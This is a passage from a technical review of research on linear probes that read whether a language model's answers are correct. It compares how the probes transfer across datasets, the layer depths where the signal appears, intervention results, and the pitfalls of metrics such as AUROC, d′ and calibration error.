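The researchers also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, and this probe performed much worse on mathematics. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the amount of data could explain part of the difference, because the Instruct model gave one answer per problem, for at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model gave more than 6,000 intermediate answers.

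### New questions for the same model

Other probes also failed to transfer to new datasets, as Gemma's trivia probe did on MNLI. The table shows results for the eight models in which Cho and colleagues tested this. The last two columns give averages over three other datasets: SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (checking claims). All the probes used five dimensions, so the TruthfulQA scores differ from the best ones given earlier.

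| Model (AUROC) | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, probe trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, probe trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
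| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Mistral's probe has one of the best scores on TruthfulQA but the worst on the other datasets, where it tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. The information is still present, since new probes trained on each dataset had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.96 across the eight models. On a further dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47, while a new probe reached 0.99. There is therefore a signal across both models and datasets, but the direction that reveals it often changes with the dataset.

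In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a large difference between models in how well correctness probes transfer between datasets. Kazei trained linear probes to predict whether an answer would be right, using activations from just before its first token. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA and a new set called ConfabQA) and tested on the other two. Kazei measured each probe's margin, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

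In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's accuracy margin over always giving the same prediction averaged 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 points on a new one, so the probe kept about 81% of its margin. The figures were −54% for Gemma 2 2B and −14% for Qwen3 1.7B, meaning that on new datasets their probes were, on average, less accurate than always giving the same prediction.

These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Qwen's margin was small to begin with, so a slight change in it produces a large percentage. Accuracy also depends on the threshold that divides "right" from "wrong". Suppose a model answers 20% of a new dataset correctly, and a probe ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its threshold labels half of all the answers "right". The AUROC is 1, but the accuracy is 70%, below the 80% from always predicting "wrong". A negative margin can therefore come from either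 a misplaced threshold or a lost signal.

Refusals explain little of Llama's result. Llama refused to answer 63% of PopQA questions, compared with 2% for Qwen, and refusals count as incorrect. But when Kazei removed them, the Llama probe's advantage over predictions from the question text only fell from 25 points to 21. Qwen3 4B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, had an advantage of only 6 points on the same dataset, so Llama's stronger signal is probably not due to its size.

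Llama probes did not consistently transfer best in the other studies. In the trivia experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the Qwen 2.5 7B direction transferred better to birth years and cities than the Llama 3.1 8B direction did. Among probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the Qwen2 7B probe did slightly better on new datasets than the Llama 3.2 3B probe. How well a probe transfers seems to depend on the particular model and pair of datasets, and model family is a poor predictor.

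One explanation for these failures is that a probe learns to track both the model's accuracy and its output consistency, meaning how strongly its answers concentrate on one option. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a multiple-choice question right. Unlike probing, this training changes the model, but the prediction target is the same as in the forecasting studies. The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed output consistency on other subjects. There, a model that reliably picks the same wrong option would be confident in it. If probes behave similarly, the part of the signal that generalises would miss the errors a model makes most consistently.

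### Two ways to train a more general probe

One remedy is to train on several datasets together, so that the probe has to learn a direction that works for all of them. Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on one they had left out. This raised the average AUROC in all five newer models, to between 0.73 and 0.91 (last column of the table above). The largest gain was in Mistral, from 0.394 to 0.806. The GPT-2 models hardly improved. They differ from the newer models in both size and training, so the reason is unclear from this study. Some of the gain may come simply from training questions that resemble the test questions more closely than those in TruthfulQA do.

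Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used only TriviaQA for training and changed the labels. They wanted to detect whether an answer the model had written was right. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False", and they trained the probe to predict whether that word fitted, meaning that a right answer was marked "True" or a wrong answer "False".

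All four combinations were equally common in training, so every answer was as likely to carry one word as the other, and the label can't be predicted from the answer alone. If right answers tend to be shorter, an ordinary probe can succeed by detecting short answers, but length alone doesn't help a probe predict the new labels.

The probes were small neural networks, tested in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Without retraining, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. Ordinary right/wrong probes scored 0.61 to 0.69 on HaluEval and 0.54 to 0.64 on PopQA. The new labels helped in five of the six comparisons, even though the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself in Gemma and Llama.

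The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the new probes used activations from the added word and the ordinary probes used activations from the end of the answer. A neural network probe could still use answer length, by predicting from the length whether the answer is right and then comparing that prediction with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may combine cues in this way.

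The new probes scored similarly across the models at the added word, but not when the researchers applied them to answers without it. Gemma's probe still reached 0.70, while those for Llama and Qwen did no better than chance.

These results help to interpret Kazei's finding, because both studies tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. A logistic regression probe trained on TriviaQA reached 0.65 on PopQA in Llama but was indistinguishable from chance in Gemma, which matches the contrast Kazei reported. The neural network, however, reached 0.65 in Gemma, close to its 0.68 in Llama. Gemma's activations seem to contain information that carries over to PopQA, but in a form that this linear probe missed.

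Joint training produced higher scores than the new labels did, but one study used answers supplied by the datasets and the other used answers the models had generated. Both studies used HaluEval, but only Bhandari and colleagues removed the background passages that come with its questions. No one has yet compared the two methods on the same models and answers, or combined them.

### Effects on what the models answer

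A few of these studies also intervened on the models. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to Qwen2 7B's residual stream at every token while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate fell from 56% to 52%, or about 25 fewer wrong answers. Subtracting the direction raised the error rate to 61%. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

They repeated this in five more models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Across all six, the difference between adding and subtracting the direction was 2.8 to 10 points. This small but consistent effect suggests that these directions influence the answers in several families. They also erased the direction in five models, and probes then did no better than chance. That is weaker evidence, because the erasure method is designed to make linear probes fail, and they did not measure in this test whether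 the models' answers changed.

Kazei found no comparable effect from pushing the correctness direction in Qwen3 1.7B. Pushes in opposite directions had similar effects, and the few answers that changed came from the same handful of questions. Kazei used a different procedure, a single push just before the answer, so the two results do not directly conflict. However, pushing a refusal direction in Qwen turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, and moderate pushes in Gemma did the same to 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. It makes sense that refusal is easier to steer, since a model needs the relevant fact to answer correctly but not to refuse.

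Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, removed directions instead of adding them. The experiment used Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. It targeted the models' verdicts on general statements, so it tested truth probes rather than probes for the models' own answers. When answering as the scholar, the models called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' scores for those statements also shifted towards "true".

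Removing the truth directions reduced the change in the verdicts by only 0% to 13%. Scores from another probe, at the position of the answer, correlated with the verdicts at 0.82 to 0.94, but that probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less confident about the cause of the effect than about the effect itself. The models may hold the same information elsewhere, or in a form that linear probes miss, and playing a role may differ from ordinary answering.

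The persona results are compatible with the steering results. The newline in Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern. Restoring its activation had an effect, although removing that activation alone did little.

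## Where the signal appears in models with different numbers of layers

Almost every model that researchers have probed contains some information about whether its answers are correct. Whether that information appears at the same stage of processing is harder to determine, because the models have anywhere from 12 to 80 layers. Comparing them by relative depth (a layer's number divided by the total) assumes that layer 30 of a 60-layer model corresponds to layer 15 of a 30-layer one. Training doesn't guarantee this. A deeper model might finish evaluating an answer after the same number of layers as a shallower one and use the rest to refine its output, in which case the signals would line up by layer number. If the deeper model used all its extra layers for one part of the work, neither measure would line the signals up.

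### Three stages in Gemma and Qwen

The patching experiments by Kumaran and colleagues allow the most direct comparison, because they located three effects in both models with the same method. These are the relative depths at which restoring each position did most to bring back error detection:

| Position restored | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15/62 = 24% | 10/28 = 36% |
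| Newline | 30/62 = 48% | 15/28 = 54% |
| Final prompt token | 35/62 = 56% | 19/28 = 68% |

The peaks come in the same order in both models, but neither relative depth nor layer number predicts exactly where they fall. Matching Qwen's peaks by relative depth would put Gemma's at about layers 22, 33 and 42, while matching them by layer number would put them at layers 10, 15 and 19. Gemma's actual peaks are at layers 15, 30 and 35. Relative depth is much more accurate for the newline and the final token, and slightly less accurate for the last answer token.

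No other stretch factor would align the two models' peaks. The peaks for the last answer token and the newline are 15 layers apart in Gemma, compared with 5 in Qwen. The peaks for the newline and the final token are 5 layers apart in Gemma and 4 in Qwen.

Some of the mismatch may come from coarse sampling. The method description does not list the patched layers, but all three peaks in Gemma are at multiples of five. If the team patched every fifth layer, a true peak could lie up to four layers from the reported one, which is 6% of Gemma's depth and 14% of Qwen's. The gap between the two newline peaks is therefore too small to interpret, and the gaps at the other positions could shrink considerably. The shared order of the peaks is more reliable, although only five layers separate the newline and final-token peaks in Gemma.

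The ablation results give another estimate. Ablating the last answer token did the most damage at layer 22 in Gemma (35% depth) and layer 10 in Qwen (36%). This match means little, because the damage in Gemma was almost as great at layers 0 and 10. The depth at which the damage ends is clearer. In Gemma, d′ rose from 0.44 at layer 25 to its normal level by layer 30 (48%), while in Qwen it recovered by layer 16 (57%). By this measure too, the transition comes somewhat later in Qwen, relative to the model's depth.

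### Where a signal can be read and where it acts

The main probe results for Qwen come from layer 20, five layers after the newline's patching peak. In Gemma, the main probe results and the newline's patching peak are both at layer 30. Judged by the probe layers alone, the signal would be at 71% depth in Qwen and 48% in Gemma, a much larger gap than the one between the patching peaks.

One likely reason is that information can stay readable at the newline long after other positions have copied it. Restoring the newline at layer 20 affects only what later tokens copy from it after that layer. In Qwen, restoring the final prompt token works best at layer 19, so that token has probably collected most of the information by then. Restoring the newline at layer 20 would therefore be too late, even though a probe there still works well.

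In both models, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes at the newline beat the baseline across the middle and upper layers, so layer 20 is not a sharp peak either. They chose to report layer 20, which is a reasonable place to read the signal but does not mark where it arises.

The depth at which a signal acts can also differ between behaviours. In the March experiments on stated confidence, steering Gemma's newline worked best at layers 21 to 25, or 34% to 40% depth. Restoring the newline had the greatest effect on Gemma's Y/N verdicts at layer 30. The model and token are the same in both cases, so the difference isn't due to the number of layers, but it could come from the behaviour, the prompt or the type of intervention.

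Most of the evidence from other models comes from probes alone, so it shows only where correctness can be read.

### Best layers in two surveys

Cho and colleagues trained probes on supplied answers throughout 11 models and recorded the layer with the highest AUROC:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 11 | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 23 | 100% |
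| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8 | 56% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 15 | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 46% |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 23 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 | 69% |

The layer numbers start from 0, and the percentages add one before dividing, so layer 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers is at 100%.

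Three of these models have 28 layers, and correctness is easiest to read at layer 12 in one, layer 16 in another and layer 20 in the third. Two have 32 layers, and their best layers are 16 and 23. The number of layers therefore does not determine which layer is best. Family does not determine it either, since the two Qwen2 models have the same number of layers but their best layers are four apart.

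Cho and colleagues conclude that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the contrast between GPT-2 and the other models, which also differ from it in age and training. The eight newer models show no such trend. The larger Qwen2 model peaks later than the smaller one, and the three Llama models peak at 56%, 46% and 53% in order of size.

For the forecasts by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which use activations from the end of the question, these are the best layers on trivia, with percentages calculated in the same way:

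| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 96% |

The best layers for predicting correctness are spread over half the network's depth, but the curve of AUROC by layer is more similar across models. In general, AUROC is low in early layers, rises, and levels off around the middle. The depth at which the signal becomes readable varies less between models than the depth at which it is strongest.

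Both surveys tested the same version of Mistral 7B. Its best layer was 23 for supplied answers and 16 for forecasts, a difference of 22% of the model's depth. That is as large as many of the differences between models. The surveys used different tokens, questions and kinds of correctness, and any of these could have changed which layer was best.

The best layer depends on the questions, even when the model and token stay the same. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was layer 76 for trivia, 72 for cities, 40 for Olympic medals, and 32 for both simple arithmetic and word problems. These layers span 41% to 96% of the model's depth, a wider range than Cho and colleagues found across all eight of their newer models.

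The choice of layer matters much more for arithmetic than for cities or medals. For arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.979 at layer 32 but 0.835 at layer 76, so the signal is much easier to read in the first half of this model. For cities, choosing layer 72 over layer 76 raised the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.890, and for medals, choosing layer 40 over layer 76 raised it only from 0.772 to 0.794.

A very early peak is a reason to doubt that the probe has found a signal of correctness inside the model. For word problems, Ministral's best layer was layer 2 of 36, with an AUROC of 0.637. By that layer, the model has done little of the computation that a multi-step problem requires. The probe may be detecting features of the question, such as its length or wording, that make errors more likely.

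### A claimed optimum at 65–70% depth

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that the best place to read correctness is about 65% to 70% of the way through a model, whatever its size or family. They tested five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 50 training questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then chose the answer to each new question that scored highest along it.

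Their search covered seven depths, from 60% to 90%, so it excluded the 53% depth where Cho and colleagues found the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B, a model in both studies. In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected depth was 60%, the shallowest tested, so an earlier layer might have been better.

In the full results for that model, the direction picked the right answer 44% of the time at 60% depth and 53% of the time at 75% depth. Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer using a separate fifth of the questions, which is good practice, but the layer they chose was not the best one on the test.

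In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 65.0% at 60% depth, 67.6% at 70% and 67.8% at 75%. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so there is no clear peak. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has a clear peak at 70% depth, where accuracy was about 61%, compared with 53% at both 60% and 75%.

The paper also misstates the number of layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, giving 32 instead of 28. The reported best layer, 22, would be at 69% depth in a 32-layer model but 79% in a 28-layer one. The results support 60% to 75% depth as a reasonable range to search for a signal in these models, but they do not establish a best depth for all models.

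### What distorts a comparison of peaks

The same layer can be reported at different depths depending on how layers are numbered. Cho and colleagues place Mistral's best layer at 75% depth in one part of their paper and 72% in another, but both figures describe layer 23 of 32. When numbering starts at 0, layer 23 is the 24th layer, and 24 divided by 32 is 75%. The 72% comes from dividing 23 by 32. Some software instead counts the starting vectors as layer 0, which makes the first real layer number 1.

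Whether layers are numbered from zero or one affects relative depth more in models with fewer layers. Kumaran and colleagues report results for a layer 0, so their numbering appears to start at zero. Adding one to each layer in the patching table would move Gemma's peaks 1.6 percentage points deeper and Qwen's 3.6, widening every gap between the two models by two points.

One layer is 6% of a 16-layer model but only 1.6% of a 62-layer model. A difference of a few percentage points in the signal's relative depth between two such models may therefore just be rounding. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Armstrong and colleagues tested 75% and 80% depth, but both corresponded to layer 12.

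Flat peaks cause larger errors in locating the best layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B using one set of trivia questions, but layer 16 scored slightly higher in their later comparison, with an AUROC of 0.803 against 0.802. The two layers are separated by 6% of the model's depth.

If a signal is equally readable at every layer from the middle of a model to the end, small random measurement errors will decide which layer scores highest. Over many such models, the best layer would average about 75% depth, with individual results anywhere from 50% to 100%. Researchers could mistake this for a tendency to peak late, or for real differences between models, even though the signal has the same profile in all of them. The best layers for trivia in the six models above roughly fit this pattern, although real differences could also contribute.

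Testing more layers also tends to raise the highest measured score, so a deeper model can appear to have a stronger signal even if the true signal is equally strong in a shallower one. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 throughout the second half of two models, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of 8 layers in a 16-layer model will score about 0.814 on average, and the best of 31 layers in a 62-layer model will score about 0.821.

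The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers contain similar information and researchers test them on the same questions, so their errors tend to be correlated. Cho and colleagues checked for this bias by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. This changed the AUROC by 0.005 in Qwen2 7B and by 0.026 in GPT-2 Large. Both changes are small, but the second is larger than some of the differences between models in their survey.

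Finally, a comparison has to use the same token position. Within a single prompt, the patching peaks for Gemma's three positions range from 24% to 56% depth. Two studies of identical models could therefore differ by this much if one used the last answer token and the other used the end of the prompt.

### Fairer comparisons

Researchers can give every model the same number of chances simply by testing each one at the same set of relative depths. With 16 evenly spaced depths, for example, they would test every layer of a 16-layer model and about every fourth layer of a 62-layer one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues came close to this by testing every second layer in their smaller models and every fourth in their larger ones, so that each step covered 5% to 7% of the model's depth.

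They also set aside 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer and tested the probe on different questions, so that a layer that did well by chance would not inflate the final score. The chosen layer may still have scored best by chance, so the signal's location remains uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, researchers can repeat the choice on many random samples of the questions and report the range of layers chosen.

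Another option is to report the first layer that reaches 95% of the peak. Since guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, it makes sense to apply the 95% to the part above 0.5:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.95 × (peak AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a probe scores 0.70 at 40% depth, 0.79 at 50%, and 0.80 at every later depth except 80%, where it scores 0.81. The threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.31, or about 0.795, and the probe's score first exceeds it at 60% depth. On a new sample of questions, the highest score might move from 80% to 100% depth, but the score would probably still first exceed the threshold at around 60%. This measure finds the start of the plateau, which is usually easier to locate than its highest point.

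The 95% threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would give a different depth, so reports should also include the whole curve. Two models that both peak at 70% depth could have very different curves, one rising steadily and the other levelling off at 30% depth. Some methods combine several layers instead of choosing one, but they give less information about where the signal is.

### Why correctness is easier to read from the middle onwards

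Despite these problems, the results fairly consistently show that early layers predict correctness poorly and that most newer models score best somewhere between the middle and final layers.

The simplest explanation is that a model has to process the question and the answer before it can evaluate how well they fit together. The order of the patching peaks in Gemma and Qwen is the most direct evidence for this, but it covers only two models. The explanation also doesn't account for why the signal sometimes weakens again near the last layer.

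The signal may decline in later layers because the last layers prepare the next token, and information about correctness becomes harder to separate from the other information needed for that. Cho and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of its activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary. It rose from about 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 at layers 30 to 32. They suggest that the model expands its vectors again before choosing from its vocabulary. The best layer for reading correctness, layer 23, comes just before this expansion.

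But other models do not show such a decline. The best layer is the last one in all three GPT-2 models, and for trivia it is four layers from the end in Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues read only the final layer of reasoning models, and their probes still worked well. Preparing the next token may weaken the signal in some models, but it does not generally erase it.

Cho and colleagues compared the weights of probes from different layers and averaged the similarities across models. They found three phases, with boundaries at about 30% and 70% depth. The average similarity between layers was 0.81 in the last phase, compared with 0.58 in the middle phase. They conclude that the signal becomes linearly readable only in the last phase.

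Their own best layers do not fit this conclusion well, since in six of the eight newer models the best layer comes before 70% depth. A better interpretation is that correctness is already readable in the middle phase, but its direction keeps changing from one layer to the next. The direction then settles in the last phase, whether or not the AUROC improves. A probe from the middle of a model may therefore not work a few layers later.

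Different models may also pass through a similar sequence of representations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) tests this by comparing which texts have similar activations at each layer. In one example, the researchers searched a collection for the ten texts whose activations at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B were closest to those of a chosen text. Seven of them were also among the ten closest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

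This method compares distances only within each model, so it works even when two models have activation vectors of different lengths. If models broadly share a sequence of representations, information about correctness should become readable at corresponding points in that sequence. But agreement about which texts are similar is only indirect evidence that it does. Many of the neighbouring texts in the example ended by asking the reader to follow an account on Twitter, so both layers could have been responding to that phrase. The researchers argue from comparisons at other layers that such obvious features do not explain the agreement in general.

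The example also illustrates that corresponding layers need not have the same relative depth. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. One pair of layers cannot establish how the two models line up. A better test than comparing percentages would be to match each layer of one model to the most similar layer of another, then compare how well correctness can be read at the matched layers. If the results agreed better after matching, much of the apparent disagreement about where the signal appears would come from using relative depth as the scale.

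### Looped models

Relative depth is hardest to define for looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies its 48 layers four times. The main experiment on layers used linear probes to rank finished candidate answers by quality. The candidates came from public datasets, so the experiment did not test how the model evaluates its own answers. Kirin measured how often the probe's top choice was among the best candidates, which would happen 28% of the time by chance.

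At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. On the third loop it was about as accurate as probes on the last layers of the fourth, which succeeded 61% to 64% of the time. Layer 8 is 19% of the way through the 48-layer stack on every loop, but about 5%, 30% and 55% of the way through all 192 layer applications on the first three loops. Plotted against all 192 applications, the result looks much like the curves from ordinary models, with a weak signal at the start and a plateau from around the middle.

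In an ordinary model, a middle layer might be a good place to read correctness because training has given that layer a special role, or because a lot of processing has already taken place, and it is difficult to tell which. Ouro helps to separate these explanations because layer 8 has the same weights on every loop and only its input changes. The improvement across loops must therefore come from the earlier processing.

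The signal also seems to grow stronger without changing direction much. Kirin applied probes trained on the fourth loop to the first loop without retraining. At layers 16 and 24, their accuracy was within about two percentage points of probes trained on the first loop, so the first loop may already contain a weaker version of the same signal.

The first-loop signal is faint. Probes that Kirin trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, which is more often than chance, and it is unclear why. At layer 8 on the first loop, the success rate of the probe trained on unshuffled labels was only 6 percentage points higher than that of the shuffled-label probe, compared with 19 points higher on the fourth loop.

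The rise across loops also appeared in three other Ouro models, but the best location varied. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which has 24 layers, a probe at layer 12 on the third loop succeeded 62% of the time. Probes at layers 18 and 23 on the fourth loop reached only 56% and 55%.

Describing a location in a looped model therefore requires both a layer and a loop. Huginn, another model that Kirin tested, repeats a four-layer block a variable number of times, 32 on average during training. Accuracy in Huginn rose from 33% after the first repetition to 44% after the eighth, but the eighth repetition has no fixed relative depth because the total number of repetitions can change between runs.

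## How baseline accuracy affects comparisons between models

A difference in probe scores between two models is as hard to interpret as a difference in depth, because each probe has to detect a different set of mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. The weaker model gets only the 60 easiest right, and the stronger one also gets 20 of the other 40 right. Both contain a signal that only distinguishes the 60 easy questions from the 40 hard ones. In the weaker model, this signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. In the stronger model, 20 of the 80 right answers are on hard questions and get the same score as the errors. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 60/80 × 1 + 20/80 × 0.5, or about 0.88.

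The signal is the same in both models, but the labels it has to predict differ. For this reason, *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) excludes comparisons between error detectors for different models.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which judged their own trivia answers with a Y or an N, show how much depends on the choice of measure. Besides d′, which measures sensitivity, signal detection theory defines a criterion (c), which measures bias. If H is the share of right answers that a model endorses, F is the share of wrong answers that it endorses, and z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, then:

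d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is 0 when a model rejects right answers as often as it endorses wrong ones, and it is negative when the model leans towards "correct". The z-scores are 1.64 and 0.01 for Qwen and 2.17 and 0.50 for Gemma, so their criteria are:

- Qwen: c = −½ (1.64 + 0.01) = −0.83
- Gemma: c = −½ (2.17 + 0.50) = −1.34

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 75.5% | 58.5% |
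| Right answers endorsed (H) | about 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Wrong answers endorsed (F) | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| d′ | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Criterion | −1.34 | −0.83 |

(One figure in the paper by Kumaran and colleagues gives Gemma's rates as 98% and 68%, but the rates in this table are the ones that reproduce its d′ and criterion.)

Qwen flags half of its errors and Gemma less than a third, yet their sensitivity (d′) is almost equal. The difference comes from bias, as Qwen labels answers wrong more readily. With its own d′ and Qwen's criterion, Gemma would flag about 50% of its errors, roughly 340 more than it did, but it would also reject about 180 more correct answers.

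Some bias towards "correct" makes sense for a model that is usually right. Under the normal-curve assumptions behind d′, the criterion that gives the most accurate verdicts is ln(share wrong / share right) / d′, which is −0.67 for Gemma and −0.21 for Qwen. Both models lean further towards "correct" than these values, by similar amounts, so their difference in bias is about what their difference in accuracy would justify. With only two models, this could be a coincidence.

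Neither d′ nor the criterion is a fixed property of a model. On the neutral sentence pairs in MNLI, Gemma's d′ was 0.53 and its criterion was 0.15, a slight lean towards "incorrect". When Gemma judged answers to trivia questions, its criterion moved from −1.14 for its own answers to −0.78 for plausible wrong answers by GPT-4o and −0.33 for clearly wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this shift as a weakening bias, although Gemma endorsed at least 97% of right answers throughout. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, so it moves towards zero when the wrong answers become easier to reject, even if the model's standard for endorsing an answer stays the same. This effect cannot explain the gap between Gemma and Qwen, because their d′ values are close.

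The two formulas also assume that the evidence for right answers varies as much as the evidence for wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested this assumption on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of each answer. The ratio of the two spreads, which would be 1 if they were equal, ranged from 0.78 in a Mistral model to 1.18 in a Llama model. If the spreads are also unequal for verdicts, d′ depends partly on the model's criterion, so two models with the same d′ but different criteria are only roughly equal in sensitivity.

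### Scores that change with the share of errors

Verdict accuracy is the least suitable measure for comparing models, because it depends on how often each model's answers are correct. Always giving the verdict "correct" would score 75.5% on Gemma's answers and 58.5% on Qwen's. Gemma's verdicts were right more often than Qwen's (about 82% of the time, compared with 76%), but they beat this baseline by 6 points, while Qwen's beat it by 18.

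Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, also depends on baseline accuracy. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers would have a precision of about 56% on Gemma's answers and 74% on Qwen's. The detector is equally good in both cases, but Gemma answers more questions correctly, so the detector flags more correct answers by mistake.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) also depends on a model's baseline accuracy. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of answers that are wrong, which is about 0.25 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen. *U-Space* (2026), which compares measures of uncertainty in three models, therefore advises against comparing AUPRC across models.

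Calibration measures also favour the more accurate model. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show what happens when a model has accuracy a and gives every answer the same confidence q:

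calibration error = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If Gemma and Qwen both reported 90% confidence in every answer, their calibration errors would be 0.145 and 0.315, and their Brier scores 0.21 and 0.34 (lower is better for both measures). Gemma would seem better calibrated because it is more accurate, although neither model's confidence would help identify its wrong answers. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Yang and colleagues found that a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger lead in calibration, with a correlation of −0.67 (negative because lower calibration error is better).

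AUROC does not depend on the share of questions a model gets right, because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, showed this with seven models that answered the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. The models were about twice as accurate in English, and the probability they gave their answers had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap was essentially unchanged when Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until the accuracies matched.

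### The errors that remain

AUROC depends on which errors a model makes. When Grimbly kept the same models but only the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC fell to 0.54, below the African figure.

As models become more accurate, the mix of errors they make changes, because they stop making some kinds of error before others. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples. It found that these errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Since larger models usually make fewer errors overall, self-consistent errors tend to make up a larger share of their errors.

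Self-consistent errors are also the hardest to detect. The researchers tested four kinds of detection method on equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors, so that how common each type was could not affect the result. All four did worse on the self-consistent errors. Methods that look for disagreement between samples were bound to do worse, because the samples agree. But the other methods did worse too, which suggests that a model may show few signs of doubt about a mistake it makes every time. This fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that a model's confidence on unfamiliar subjects follows the consistency of its answers.

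A change in the mix of errors can lower AUROC even if the signal for each kind of error stays the same. For example, in two models of different sizes, a probe might rank right answers above inconsistent errors 90% of the time and above self-consistent errors 60% of the time. If the smaller model made 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, the probe's AUROC would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.83. If the larger model made 100 of each, it would be 0.75. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the signal weakens with size.

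Different models often make different self-consistent errors, with an overlap of only 9.6% in one comparison, so a second model can help detect them. Passing the answers to that model and adding a probe on its hidden states improved detection. However, the combined method no longer measures self-evaluation, because the second model may simply know the right answer.

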